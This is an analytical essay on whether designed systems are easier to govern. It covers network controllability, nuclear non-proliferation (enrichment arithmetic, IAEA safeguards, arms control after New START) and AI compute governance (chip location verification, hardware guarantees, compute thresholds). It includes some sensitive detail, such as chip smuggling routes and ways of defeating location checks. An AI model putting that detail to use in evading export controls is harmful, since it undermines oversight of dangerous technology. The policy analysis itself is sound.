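Here x lists the states of all N nodes, A contains the strength of each link between them, u is the set of signals that a controller sends in, and B specifies which nodes receive them. The engineer Rudolf Kalman's test determines whether such a system is controllable, but it requires the strength of every link, which researchers seldom know. Liu and colleagues therefore used structural controllability, a property that a network has if its pattern of links makes it controllable for almost any link strengths.

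The answer comes from counting links. A matching is a set of links in which no two start at the same node and no two end at the same node. Let M be the number of links in the largest possible matching. The number of driver nodes, meaning nodes that need a signal of their own, is then

max(1, N − M)

In a chain of three nodes, where the first influences the second and the second influences the third, both links can belong to the matching. The network therefore needs 3 − 2 = 1 driver, which is the first node. A controller can bring all three nodes to the desired state by varying one signal to that node over time.

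A hub that points to three leaves has four nodes and three links, but all the links start at the hub, so only one can belong to a matching. The network therefore needs 4 − 1 = 3 drivers, because the leaves all receive the same signal. If one leaf changes at a rate of twice the hub's value and another at three times the hub's value, then three times the first leaf's value minus twice the second's never changes, whatever the hub does. A controller has to reach two of the leaves directly, as well as the hub.

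Liu and colleagues applied the method to 37 real networks. These are some of their results.

| Network | Share of nodes that need their own signal |
|---|---|
| Gene regulation in yeast and the bacterium *E. coli* | 75–97% |
| Food webs | 27–54% |
| Metabolism in three organisms | 30–38% |
| Nervous system of a worm | 17% |
| Trust between people, including users of three websites | 5–67% |
| Contacts within organisations | 1–4% |
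| Electronic circuits | 23–24% |
| Texas power grid | 33% |
| Peer-to-peer computer networks | 55–58% |

The researchers had expected gene networks to need few drivers, because their purpose is to control cells, and social networks to need many. They found roughly the opposite, although the trust networks vary widely. The engineered networks are more relevant to the design claim, and they do not cluster together. The Texas grid needs about as many drivers as yeast metabolism, and the circuits need more than the worm's nervous system. Sparse networks in which a few nodes have most of the links generally needed more drivers than dense networks with evenly spread links. Randomly rewiring the networks while keeping the number of links into and out of each node usually changed the results little.

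Another way of sorting networks by how they can be controlled also mixes designed systems with undesigned ones. McGill University's *Making life simpler for control freaks* describes a scheme that groups food systems with electrical circuits and the internet, and brains with social networks.

### Why the network figures are unreliable

The particular percentages do not deserve much trust. Cowan, Chastain and colleagues (2012) pointed out in *Nodal Dynamics, Not Degree Distributions, Determine the Structural Controllability of Complex Networks* that the method assumes a node left alone never changes, unless the data include a link from the node to itself. Most real nodes do change on their own. For example, proteins break down, and nerve cells return to rest.

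Adding this tendency gives every node a link to itself. Those links form a matching of size N, so the formula gives max(1, 0) = 1, and one signal is enough for any network. In the hub example, the leaves now fade at different rates, so the combination that could never change begins to change. The one signal may still have to enter the network at many points, which can number in the thousands, so *Controlling edge dynamics in complex networks* (2011) distinguishes driver nodes from driven nodes.

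Cowan and colleagues do not believe that one signal could control a real ecosystem or power grid in practice. They think their result should prompt other questions, such as whether control would need impossibly large inputs. They also point out that reaching a state is easier than staying there. To hold three quantities at chosen values, a controller needs at least three independent inputs, a requirement that resembles Ashby's law. Holding a state is also closer to what governments want, because a treaty is of little use if it meets its target only briefly.

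Real systems are also nonlinear, so effects need not be proportional to causes. *Structure-based control of complex networks with nonlinear dynamics* (Zañudo, Yang and Albert, 2016) uses a method for such systems. It aims only to bring a network into one of the stable patterns it can settle into by itself, as when a cell becomes one of its possible types. To do this, a controller overrides at least one node in every feedback loop, along with every node that no other node influences. The hub with three leaves has no loops, so controlling the hub is enough.

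Gene networks needed 1–18% of their nodes under the later method, down from 75–96% under the earlier one. Social networks needed more than 21%, so the ranking reversed. Electronic circuits needed relatively few, like food webs and gene networks.

Part of the difference comes from the goal, because forcing a system into any possible state takes far more control than moving it between states it can sustain by itself. The choice of nodes to control also differs. Jiang and Lai (2019), in *Irrelevance of linear controllability to nonlinear dynamical networks*, simulated collapsed networks of plants and their pollinators and tested which species could bring back the rest if managers kept its numbers up. Well-connected species usually worked best, whereas the linear method favoured poorly connected ones. In a yeast gene network, some of the genes that the linear method picked most often could not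 restore the system at all. Gates and Rocha (2016), in *Control of complex networks requires both structure and dynamics*, likewise found that relying on a wiring diagram alone can lead researchers to pick too many or too few control points.

Social networks call for extra caution because their nodes are people, who may notice that someone is trying to steer them. In *Social Imaginaries, Structuration, Learning, and Collibration*, Jessop warns against borrowing mathematical models of complexity without allowing for this.

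The studies disagree about which networks are easy to control, but in all of them control depends on the pattern of links, the behaviour of the nodes and the goal. Researchers can assess these without knowing whether people designed the network. This doesn't prove that design makes no difference, since design could affect any of the three.

### What human origin adds

A regulator can still start with more knowledge of a system if people designed it. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (Liu and Barabási, 2015) lists three things one must know to control a system fully: which parts affect one another, what rules govern those effects and what the numerical values in those rules are. Biologists have mapped fewer than 20% of the possible interactions between human proteins, whereas a car maker has drawings of every part. However, designers do not always know all three. Engineers may have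 an accurate map of a communication network but no equation for how its traffic behaves, and AI developers know the value of every parameter in a neural network but cannot simply work out its behaviour from those values.

The larger advantage is that designers can change what control depends on. They can add slack between parts that are too tightly coupled, or add a governor like James Watt's, which reduced the steam supply when an engine ran too fast. They can duplicate links whose failure would leave a controller needing more inputs. After the Three Mile Island accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission required plants to show operators the relief valve's actual position.

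Designed systems are easier to predict and steer only when somebody designs them for control and accepts the trade-offs. Cars and aircraft are easy to steer because nobody would buy them otherwise. They are poor evidence about designed systems in general, because people build many systems for speed, low cost or resistance to outside interference. For example, the designers of peer-to-peer networks chose not to have a central operator.

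## Are nuclear weapons controllable because people designed them?

Governments have limited the spread of nuclear weapons largely because the essential ingredient is hard to make, which no engineer chose. Engineers added locks to warheads and places for cameras in nuclear plants, but these have helped with other problems. Supporters of the design claim still often give nuclear weapons as their first example of a dangerous technology that people have kept under control.

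### Why fissile material is the bottleneck

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, in which each atom that splits releases neutrons that split others. In practice, this means highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Natural uranium is unsuitable because only 0.7% of it is U-235, the isotope (a form of an element with a particular number of neutrons) that can sustain a chain reaction. About 99.3% is U-238, which cannot do so by itself. Plutonium is almost absent from nature, so a state has to make it in a reactor and separate it from highly radioactive spent fuel.

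U-235 and U-238 are chemically identical, so chemists cannot separate them in the usual way, with a reaction that affects only one of them. World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment* explains that every enrichment process in history has instead relied on the 1.27% difference in their mass. One pass through a machine sorts the atoms only slightly, so a plant has to repeat the process many times, which makes enrichment slow, industrial work.

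Two equations measure how much work it takes. A plant takes in feed and produces enriched uranium and a depleted waste called tails. Let F, P and T be the masses of feed, product and tails, and x the fraction of each that is U-235. No uranium disappears along the way, so

F = P × (x_product − x_tails) / (x_feed − x_tails)

and T = F − P. The amount of sorting, called separative work, is

S = P·V(x_product) + T·V(x_tails) − F·V(x_feed)

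where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x/(1 − x)). V is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the mixture becomes purer in either one. S is therefore the total value of what comes out minus the value of what went in.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, plans its inspections around the risk that 25 kg of U-235 in highly enriched uranium might go missing. At 90% enrichment, that is 25/0.9 = 27.8 kg of uranium. If the tails still contain 0.3% U-235, the plant needs

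F = 27.8 × (0.9 − 0.003) / (0.007 − 0.003) ≈ 6,230 kg

or about 6 tonnes of natural uranium, of which about 6,200 kg ends up as tails. The values of V for product, tails and feed are 1.758, 5.771 and 4.885, so the separative work is about 49 + 35,790 − 30,430, or roughly 5,400 separative work units. Six tonnes is a tiny share of the tens of thousands that the world mines every year. The ore is easy to find, and the difficulty lies in the sorting.

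The physicist John Holdren stresses in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* (2026) that neither figure depends on the technology. A better machine still has to do the same separative work, but it can do it with much less electricity. Gaseous diffusion, the main American method during the Cold War, used about 2,400 kilowatt-hours for each unit of separative work, while Holdren puts modern centrifuges at 100 to 150. Plants that use less power are harder to spot, so engineers who wanted cheaper reactor fuel have made the bomb harder to govern, although the physics has not changed.

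The bottleneck also doesn't separate civilian uses from military ones. Most power reactors run on uranium with about 5% U-235. By Holdren's calculation, reaching that level takes 71% of the work of reaching 93%, because most of the work is removing U-238 at the start. Physics makes fissile material scarce, but governments still need a way to know what each enrichment plant is for.

### What if bombs had been easy to make?

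In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used a thought experiment to show how much depends on this scarcity. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933. Bostrom imagines that Szilard had instead discovered an easy way to set one off, by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass, which does not work in reality.

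In this imaginary world, Szilard wants other physicists to stop publishing. Few will listen unless he tells them why, but telling them spreads the secret. If he persuades President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics, thousands of students and professors will lose their field and wonder what was so dangerous about it. Some of them will work it out, and scientists abroad will discover it anyway.

The government could then try to control the materials. It could not abolish metal, but it might ban glass and confiscate batteries, and it might have enough public support to do so after a few cities had been destroyed. Some people would hide what they had. Among millions of people able to destroy a city, a few would want to, out of hatred, for ransom or out of curiosity. Even Bostrom's optimistic version includes police raids, paid informers and summary executions, and many cities are still destroyed.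 He concludes that "we were lucky that making nukes turned out to be hard".

People would have designed this bomb just as much as they designed the real one, and they would have a complete and probably much simpler specification for it. If it would still be nearly ungovernable, then human design is not sufficient for governability. Even the weak form of the design claim, which says only that somebody could have made the system easier to govern, would be doubtful. Nobody could have chosen different properties for glass and electricity, and one government's decision not to build the bomb would have done little to stop others who had a battery from building it.

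Bostrom also describes a milder case in which five semi-skilled people would need a year to make a small bomb. He thinks most cities might survive that, although a well-funded terrorist group would be far more dangerous than it is now. The difficulty of making a bomb is a matter of degree, and real nuclear weapons happen to be very hard to make.

The physicist Michael Nielsen is unsure whether any deep reason rules out "easy nukes", meaning nuclear weapons that are easy to build. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), he calculates that the energy in a one-kilotonne explosion would cost only about $50,000 if bought as electricity. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first bombs, cost more than $20 billion in today's money, so the expense did not come from the energy.

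Nielsen also considers the argument that if such an explosion were easy, it would have happened by accident long ago and nobody would be here to discuss it. He thinks this fails because accidents produce only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter. People who understand physics search deliberately, and can find in a decade what chance would not produce in billions of years. This makes the ability to design things a source of danger as well as a means of control.

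The thought experiment leaves out Nielsen's point that risks depend on circumstances as well as on natural law. A virus, for example, is much less dangerous in a population that is already immune. Similarly, physics makes fissile material hard to produce, but people decide how much of it exists and how well to guard it.

In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), a reply to an early version of the paper, the economist Robin Hanson doubted that technology is making the world more prone to such disasters and worried about relying too heavily on governance. These are good reasons not to set up a global police state based on a thought experiment, but they do not affect the narrower point that real nuclear bombs are easier to control than ones made of household materials would be.

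Besides the scarcity of material, it was lucky that by the mid-1960s both superpowers could retaliate after a nuclear attack, which gave each less reason to strike first. Submarines were especially useful for retaliation because they are hard to find underwater. Bostrom asks what would have happened if submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect. Whoever fired first might have expected to escape nearly unharmed, and mutual fear could have led to war. Deterrence therefore depended on nature as well as design, because engineers built the submarines but relied on the sea to hide them.

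### Locks on warheads

A permissive action link is a coded lock that prevents anyone from arming a warhead without authorization from higher command. President Kennedy ordered these locks for American weapons in Europe in 1962, when allied forces stood ready to use some of those weapons. *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (Trager, 2022) reports that the United States later shared the technology with the Soviet Union. Sharing it with an enemy was unusual, but locks on Soviet warheads also protected Americans.

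Permissive action links are about the best example of design making a dangerous system easier to govern. The owner of a warhead wants its destructive power but does not want a thief or a rogue officer to be able to use it. Unlike a hurricane, a warhead can be fitted with a lock that prevents unauthorized use without reducing its power.

Even so, a state may choose not to install the lock. British governments left such locks off their submarine missiles so that a crew could still retaliate if an attack had destroyed the government in London. A lock also does not restrain a president or prime minister who has the code.

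The designers of nuclear weapons have not always predicted how their weapons would behave. Before the American Castle Bravo test in 1954, scientists calculated that the bomb would release the energy of about 6 megatonnes of TNT, or 8 at most. It released 15, because an ingredient they had assumed would be inactive took part in the reaction. Fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Bostrom notes that nuclear scientists had correctly calculated a few years earlier that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, and that it is fortunate their error was in the later calculation.

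### Inspecting the plants

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most states promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and agreed to let the IAEA check. The agency's checks, which it calls safeguards, consist largely of bookkeeping. For each part of a plant, inspectors calculate

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a store begins the year with 1,000 kg of uranium, receives 200 kg, ships 300 kg and has 898 kg left, 2 kg are unaccounted for. Someone may have stolen the 2 kg, but it may also be stuck in the pipes, or the scales may be slightly off.

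In a plant that handles eight tonnes of plutonium, a 1% measurement error is 80 kg, ten times the 8 kg that the IAEA treats as significant. Inspectors therefore do not rely on measurements alone. They also seal containers and install cameras. A seal shows whether someone has opened a container, though it does not stop them, so inspectors need not measure everything again on each visit.

Nuclear plants are easier to inspect if their designers expect inspectors. Designers can leave room for cameras, put measuring points where material has to pass, and avoid pipes that nobody can reach. The IAEA calls this safeguards by design, and encourages builders to consult it while the plant is still being designed. Fisheries managers, by contrast, usually have no single point where they can count all the fish.

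Safeguards can only cover the places that inspectors may enter. Before the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while the IAEA was inspecting its declared sites. The agency then asked states for wider access, and many, but not all, have granted it. In 2002 North Korea removed the agency's seals and expelled its inspectors. The seals made the breach obvious to other countries, but North Korea still tested a bomb four years later.

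Iran is a more recent example. A leaked IAEA report put Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% at 440 kg before the United States bombed its enrichment plants in June 2025. Writing in May 2026, after further American and Israeli attacks, Holdren could not say how much of that uranium Iran could still reach. Inspectors need a working relationship with the state, however well the plant is designed.

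Some critics also think the non-proliferation system undermines itself. It offers states help with civilian nuclear technology if they give up weapons, and Trager notes that scholars disagree about whether that help has led some countries to build bombs they would not otherwise have built. The worry is reasonable because much of the work of enrichment is the same for civilian and weapons programs. But countries that ask for help may already be more interested in weapons, so it is hard to tell what the help itself caused.

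### The Baruch Plan and the spread of the bomb

If human design or scarcity were enough to make nuclear weapons controllable, the best time to bring them under control would have been 1946, when only the United States had any and it had very few. That June, its representative at the United Nations, Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority that would own or control dangerous nuclear activities everywhere. Under his plan, no state could veto the punishment of violators, and the United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

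The Soviet Union wanted the ban first and the controls afterwards. It also rejected strict monitoring and sanctions, as Trager describes. The plan failed, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded two decades later, although the fissile materials were the same and the weapons were much the same kind. Satellites had made it easier to see what other countries were building, but the main difference was political. The treaty let the five states that already had the bomb keep it, and gave them a reason to stop others from getting it. Trager argues that arms control generally does not happen when it would limit the power of the powerful. That fits the different outcomes of the two proposals better than any explanation based on the bomb's origin.

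Nuclear weapons have spread less than people once feared. In March 1963, when four states had them, President Kennedy said there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975 unless efforts to stop the spread succeeded. There are nine now. South Africa built six weapons and then dismantled them, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine sent the Soviet warheads on their soil to Russia.

Treaties are only part of the reason so few countries have nuclear weapons. Kennedy was warning about what might happen if efforts to stop their spread failed, not making a forecast. Many countries that could have built a bomb did not want one or had allies that promised to protect them. Still, if enrichment had been cheap, a great many governments could have changed their minds and built one.

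### Arsenals after New START

*Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the world had about 70,300 nuclear warheads in 1986 and 12,187 at the beginning of 2026, a fall of 83%.

| State | Warheads available to the military | Total, including retired warheads |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 620 | 620 |
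| France | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 225 |
| India | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 60 | 60 |
| All nine | 9,745 | 12,187 |

Kristensen and colleagues point out that most of the decline in nuclear warheads, which officials like to credit to arms control agreements, happened in the 1990s, just after the Cold War ended. The countries that owned the warheads had become less afraid of each other, though the warheads were no easier to take apart than before.

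The total number of nuclear warheads is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired ones. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that the number available for use rose by about 130 in the year to January 2026. They count 4,012 warheads deployed with missiles and aircraft, of which 2,100 to 2,200 are on high alert. China's arsenal grew from about 600 to 620 warheads in the same year, and they expect it to keep growing.

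New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. It had allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and provided for inspections and exchanges of data. Inspections stopped when the pandemic began in 2020 and never resumed, and the two governments stopped sharing data in 2023. The counting stopped because the governments no longer allowed it, not because the design of the weapons prevented it.

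Two days after New START expired, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Russia had offered to keep the treaty's limits for another year. VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm* repeats Moscow's account that Washington never replied. The Russian newspaper Kommersant, in *Садитесь, тройка!*, attributes the lack of interest to the United States not wanting to limit itself while China was expanding its arsenal. In October 2026 it wrote that, for the first time since the 1970s, the two countries had no treaty limiting their arsenals, no tacit understanding and no talks about a new agreement. A few Cold War agreements on avoiding accidents and misunderstandings remained in force.

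The presidents of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that their joint statement contained no steps toward limits. China has long held that the other two should make deep cuts before it joins in, though the Arms Control Association noted that Xi Jinping left this condition out of his statement. Donald Trump said that the Chinese ask whether he would give up 2,000 weapons in return. He added that "once you have the nuclear weapons, it's very hard not to have them," as Kang quotes him in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control*. That difficulty has little to do with how the weapons are engineered.

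### Is this a model of successful governance?

The answer depends on the goal of governance. Governments have kept nuclear weapons from most states, and no terrorist group is known to have had one, but they have had much less success persuading the states that have these weapons to give them up. Safeguards are likewise strictest for civilian material in countries without weapons, while no international body counts the warheads in countries that have them. Britain stopped publishing figures for its deployed weapons in 2021, and France announced in 2026 that it would stop disclosing the size of its arsenal.

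Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. This is the most important achievement, but it is hard to interpret. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% in each year since the Soviet Union's first test in 1949, the chance of avoiding one for the following 77 years would be 0.99 to the power of 77, or about 46%. With an annual risk of 0.1%, it would be about 93%. Avoiding war was only about twice as likely at the lower risk, so we cannot infer from the record with much confidence which of the two risks we have faced.

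Historians also have evidence of false alarms and crises that came close to war. Bostrom reports that scholars still dispute how close, and that some think the world survived only with a good deal of luck. If they are right, the Cold War is a poor precedent for keeping the risk of catastrophe low.

The campaign against the spread of nuclear weapons is a better precedent. It worked because governments could monitor a few scarce materials and the plants that produce them, and because the strongest states wanted it to work. To repeat it with another technology, a government would have to find a required material or component that is as hard to make as enriched uranium, and engineers may not be able to create one.

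## Which parts of AI can be built so that they can be governed?

Advanced chips are the closest thing AI has to enriched uranium. To make an AI model, developers need compute, data and algorithms, which are the methods that turn data into abilities. Training produces a long list of numbers called weights, and anyone who has the weights has the model. Data, algorithms and weights are information, so people can copy them at almost no cost. Chips are physical objects, and very few companies can make the best ones.

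### What makes chips governable?

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes a detailed case for governing AI through its chips. It argues that four properties make compute a good point of intervention. Design contributed little to most of these properties.

| Property | Why compute has it | Main origin |
|---|---|---|
| Detectable | Large training runs need thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity | Physics |
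| Excludable | A chip can be in only one place, so a seller can withhold it | Physics |
| Quantifiable | People can count chips and calculate how much work they can do | Partly design |
| Concentrated supply | A few companies dominate chip design, manufacturing and the machines that print chips | Industry |

A large training run is hard to hide because it needs many chips and a lot of power. Nvidia's H100 chip, announced in 2022, performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second at 40% of its maximum speed. A run of 10^26 operations would keep 30,000 of these chips busy for about three months, and the chips alone would draw around 21 megawatts, as much as a small town. Engineers didn't choose this level of power use to help inspectors, and they would prefer to use less. If they learn to spread a run efficiently over many small sites, it will be harder to spot.

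Chips are excludable only in the sense that tractors are, and renting makes them less so, because a company in Beijing can use a chip in Malaysia over the internet without importing it.

Design matters more for measuring computation. A manufacturer specifies how many operations a chip can perform each second, so anyone who knows how many chips a data centre has can work out its capacity. But capacity is only an upper limit on use. To find out what the chips did, an inspector needs records, and engineers can decide whether a chip keeps them.

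The chip supply chain happens to be concentrated because of how the industry developed. The Dutch company ASML has been the only supplier of the machines that print the finest chip patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, because they are very hard to build. Enriching uranium is similarly difficult, but the barrier in chipmaking is less permanent because a determined rival can learn to build the machines. Sastry and colleagues list this among the risks of their own approach, since controls on chips give other countries a reason to develop a separate supply.

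### Data and algorithms

Developers can shape a model by choosing its training data, for example by leaving out texts about biological weapons. This gives them some control over their own model but none over anyone else's. A government cannot take back a data set once people around the world have copied it.

Algorithms are even harder to contain because they are ideas. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes how Chinese developers benefit from following American ones by training on the outputs of their models, reading about promising techniques in blog posts, and adopting methods that someone else has already paid to test. Secrets can also leak through spies and through researchers talking at parties. The article estimates that Chinese AI is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help. The figures are rough, but they suggest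 that even companies with strong commercial reasons to keep their methods secret cannot do so for long.

### Checking where a chip is

Chips are small enough to smuggle. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a common route, in which a shell company in a country such as Malaysia imports chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. One shipment can contain 10,000 chips.

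Location verification is meant to reveal whether a chip is still where the buyer said it would be. A server at a known location sends a message to the chip, which returns a digital signature that no other chip should be able to produce. The server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km in a millisecond, so

maximum distance in km = 200 × round-trip time in milliseconds / 2

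A reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 km from the server, or 1,500 km if the signal travelled at the full speed of light. Such a reply to a server in Singapore could therefore rule out Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 km away. A slow reply proves much less, because a busy network can delay a signal from the next building. The method also depends on the chip's key staying secret, because a smuggler who extracted it could answer from a computer near the server.

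Chip location tracking is the most mature of the proposed built-in controls. Nvidia and other companies used to object that it was untested and perhaps infeasible. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software already monitors more than 100,000 chips. It estimates their location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The number of chips monitored does not show how much smuggling the software prevents, and Nvidia has not given a deadline for the requirement.

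The loss of privacy is moderate. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that the software sends data about customers' machines to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. This gives a dominant supplier a detailed view of its customers' equipment, but a chip's location does not show Nvidia who is renting the chip or what they are doing with it.

### Checking what a chip does

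Verifying how chips are used would require them to produce records that outsiders can trust. Yonadav Shavit proposed a scheme for this in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights in its memory, and the developer would keep a full record of each training run. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and repeat small parts of the training to check that the record accounted for the fingerprints.

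Sampling works well against large violations. If a secret run used 1% of all chips, a random sample of 300 chips would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of including at least one chip from that run. If the run used a sixth as many chips, the same chance would require a sample of about 1,800.

Some chips can already sign statements about their identity and configuration, but Shavit's complete scheme remains a proposal. Outsiders still depend heavily on what companies choose to disclose. For example, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes figures on how the company divides its compute, and Anthropic says it will let independent evaluators monitor those figures. A fingerprint alone reveals nothing useful about a model, but inspectors who repeat part of a training run may see valuable secrets, so companies would want the repeated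 training done on machines that neither side could tamper with.

In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), Petrie, Aarne and colleagues propose building enforcement into the hardware. A separate processor would monitor each AI chip, and an enclosure would protect both from tampering. The processor could block a training run that exceeded an agreed limit, or prove, without revealing a model, that the model had passed a safety test. They would make the whole system open source so that rival countries could check it for back doors. The system would verify far more than location checks do, but it is much less mature, and they acknowledge that building it would be technically challenging.

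Whoever can change the rules on such a processor has power over everyone who uses it. Sastry and colleagues discuss sharing that power by requiring several parties to approve a risky training run. This would protect people from one rogue official or company, but not from an agreement among a few governments to keep everyone else out.

A cruder option is to limit how fast chips exchange data, which would make it inefficient to combine many of them for training. This would avoid the problem because nobody would hold a key or collect reports. But it would also make the chips worse for harmless work that needs many of them.

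Buyers have to accept the design, too. In July 2025, after American lawmakers proposed building tracking into AI chips, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain suspected back doors in one of its chips. Nvidia denied that the chip had any. The Clipper chip failed partly because customers distrusted it and could choose something else. Buyers of AI chips will have the same choice if another manufacturer catches up with Nvidia.

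### Chip rules at the end of 2026

The United States has so far relied more on licences than on built-in controls. Its newest export rule, in force since 19 November 2026, covers rented computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will give companies based in China or certain other countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in the values it works with. The limit equals about 750 H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

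The rule can also apply to chips that are already installed. If a data centre starts renting them to a restricted customer, it may need permission even though the chips haven't moved. Enforcement depends on data centres checking who owns their customers and keeping records.

With some exceptions, exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to several countries where the US government fears diversion, including Malaysia and Singapore. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a company that supplies Nvidia hardware in the region, told Martin that honest customers who had already passed background checks now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance". But he was willing to adopt Nvidia's tracking software if it helped them get approval.

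Congress may soon require such tracking. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on exported chips. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders agreed in early December 2026 to attach the act to the annual defence bill. The latest version would accept either location tracking or inventory monitoring. Two related measures would block sales of more advanced chips to China for at least 18 months and tighten controls on chipmaking machines. None of the three measures is law yet.

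Governments can also catch smugglers without changing the chips. In May 2026 the US Senate passed a bill that would pay whistleblowers 10–30% of the fines that result from their information, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. These payments would work for chips of any design, including those already sold.

### How compute thresholds work

Some laws use compute to decide which AI models to regulate. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53, as passed in 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later training. New York and Illinois have also passed laws on frontier AI, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states as focusing on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

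Lawmakers are really concerned about what a model can do, but compute has a practical advantage, because developers can estimate it before training begins. For the most common kind of language model, a standard approximation is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on 17 trillion tokens (fragments of words) takes about 10^26 operations. Tests of dangerous abilities would be more relevant than this count, but developers can run them only once the model exists.

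A fixed threshold is weak because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance with less compute. Hernandez and Brown (2020) found in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that the compute needed to match a landmark image classifier from 2012 had fallen 44-fold by 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year.

The pace now appears to be much faster. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from 38 tests to put AI models on a single scale of capability. They then assumed that

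C = k ln F + b

where C is a model's capability, F is its training compute and b is the quality of its algorithms. They estimated k by comparing models of different sizes that used the same training methods, and got an average of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To reach the same capability a year later, a developer therefore needs less compute by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

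The table applies this to a model that originally took 10^26 operations. The last column shows how long the run would take on 750 H100s at 40% of their maximum speed, because the new US export rule lets a data centre rent roughly that much compute to a Chinese company without a licence.

| Years later | Operations for the same capability | Time on 750 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10.6 years |
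| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 21 months |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 3.5 months |

At that rate, within two years a company with a modest cluster could train a model with capabilities that only the largest developers could previously afford, and that model would fall below California's threshold. Uranium enrichment has no equivalent, because better centrifuges do not reduce the separative work required.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues' estimates range from no improvement to a 50-fold gain each year, largely because they had only three families of models to estimate k from. At 50-fold, the same capability would take 2 × 10^24 operations after one year.

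They also assume that better algorithms help small training runs as much as large ones, which is doubtful. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates the problem with invented numbers. A technique might make a run of 10^20 operations only 1.1 times as efficient but a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient. If many techniques work this way, small developers will catch up more slowly than the table suggests.

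Even so, developers are already training leading models below the American threshold. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took considerably fewer. backslashN (2026), in the forum post *backslashN's Shortform*, calls this bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters. One reply points out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more. But a model below the threshold is outside California's definition however capable it is, though its developer may still be covered because of another model.

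Lawmakers could lower the threshold every year, but they would soon be regulating small companies and university laboratories. Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale computing alone, partly to protect privacy. The European Commission has more flexibility because it can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

Other measures have problems of their own. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested limits based partly on pretraining loss, which indicates how well a model predicts text before its developers train it further. Kaplan objects that this later training can make a model much more capable without changing the loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his figures for three OpenAI models, using Anthropic's version of a capability index that grew out of Ho and colleagues' method:

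| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

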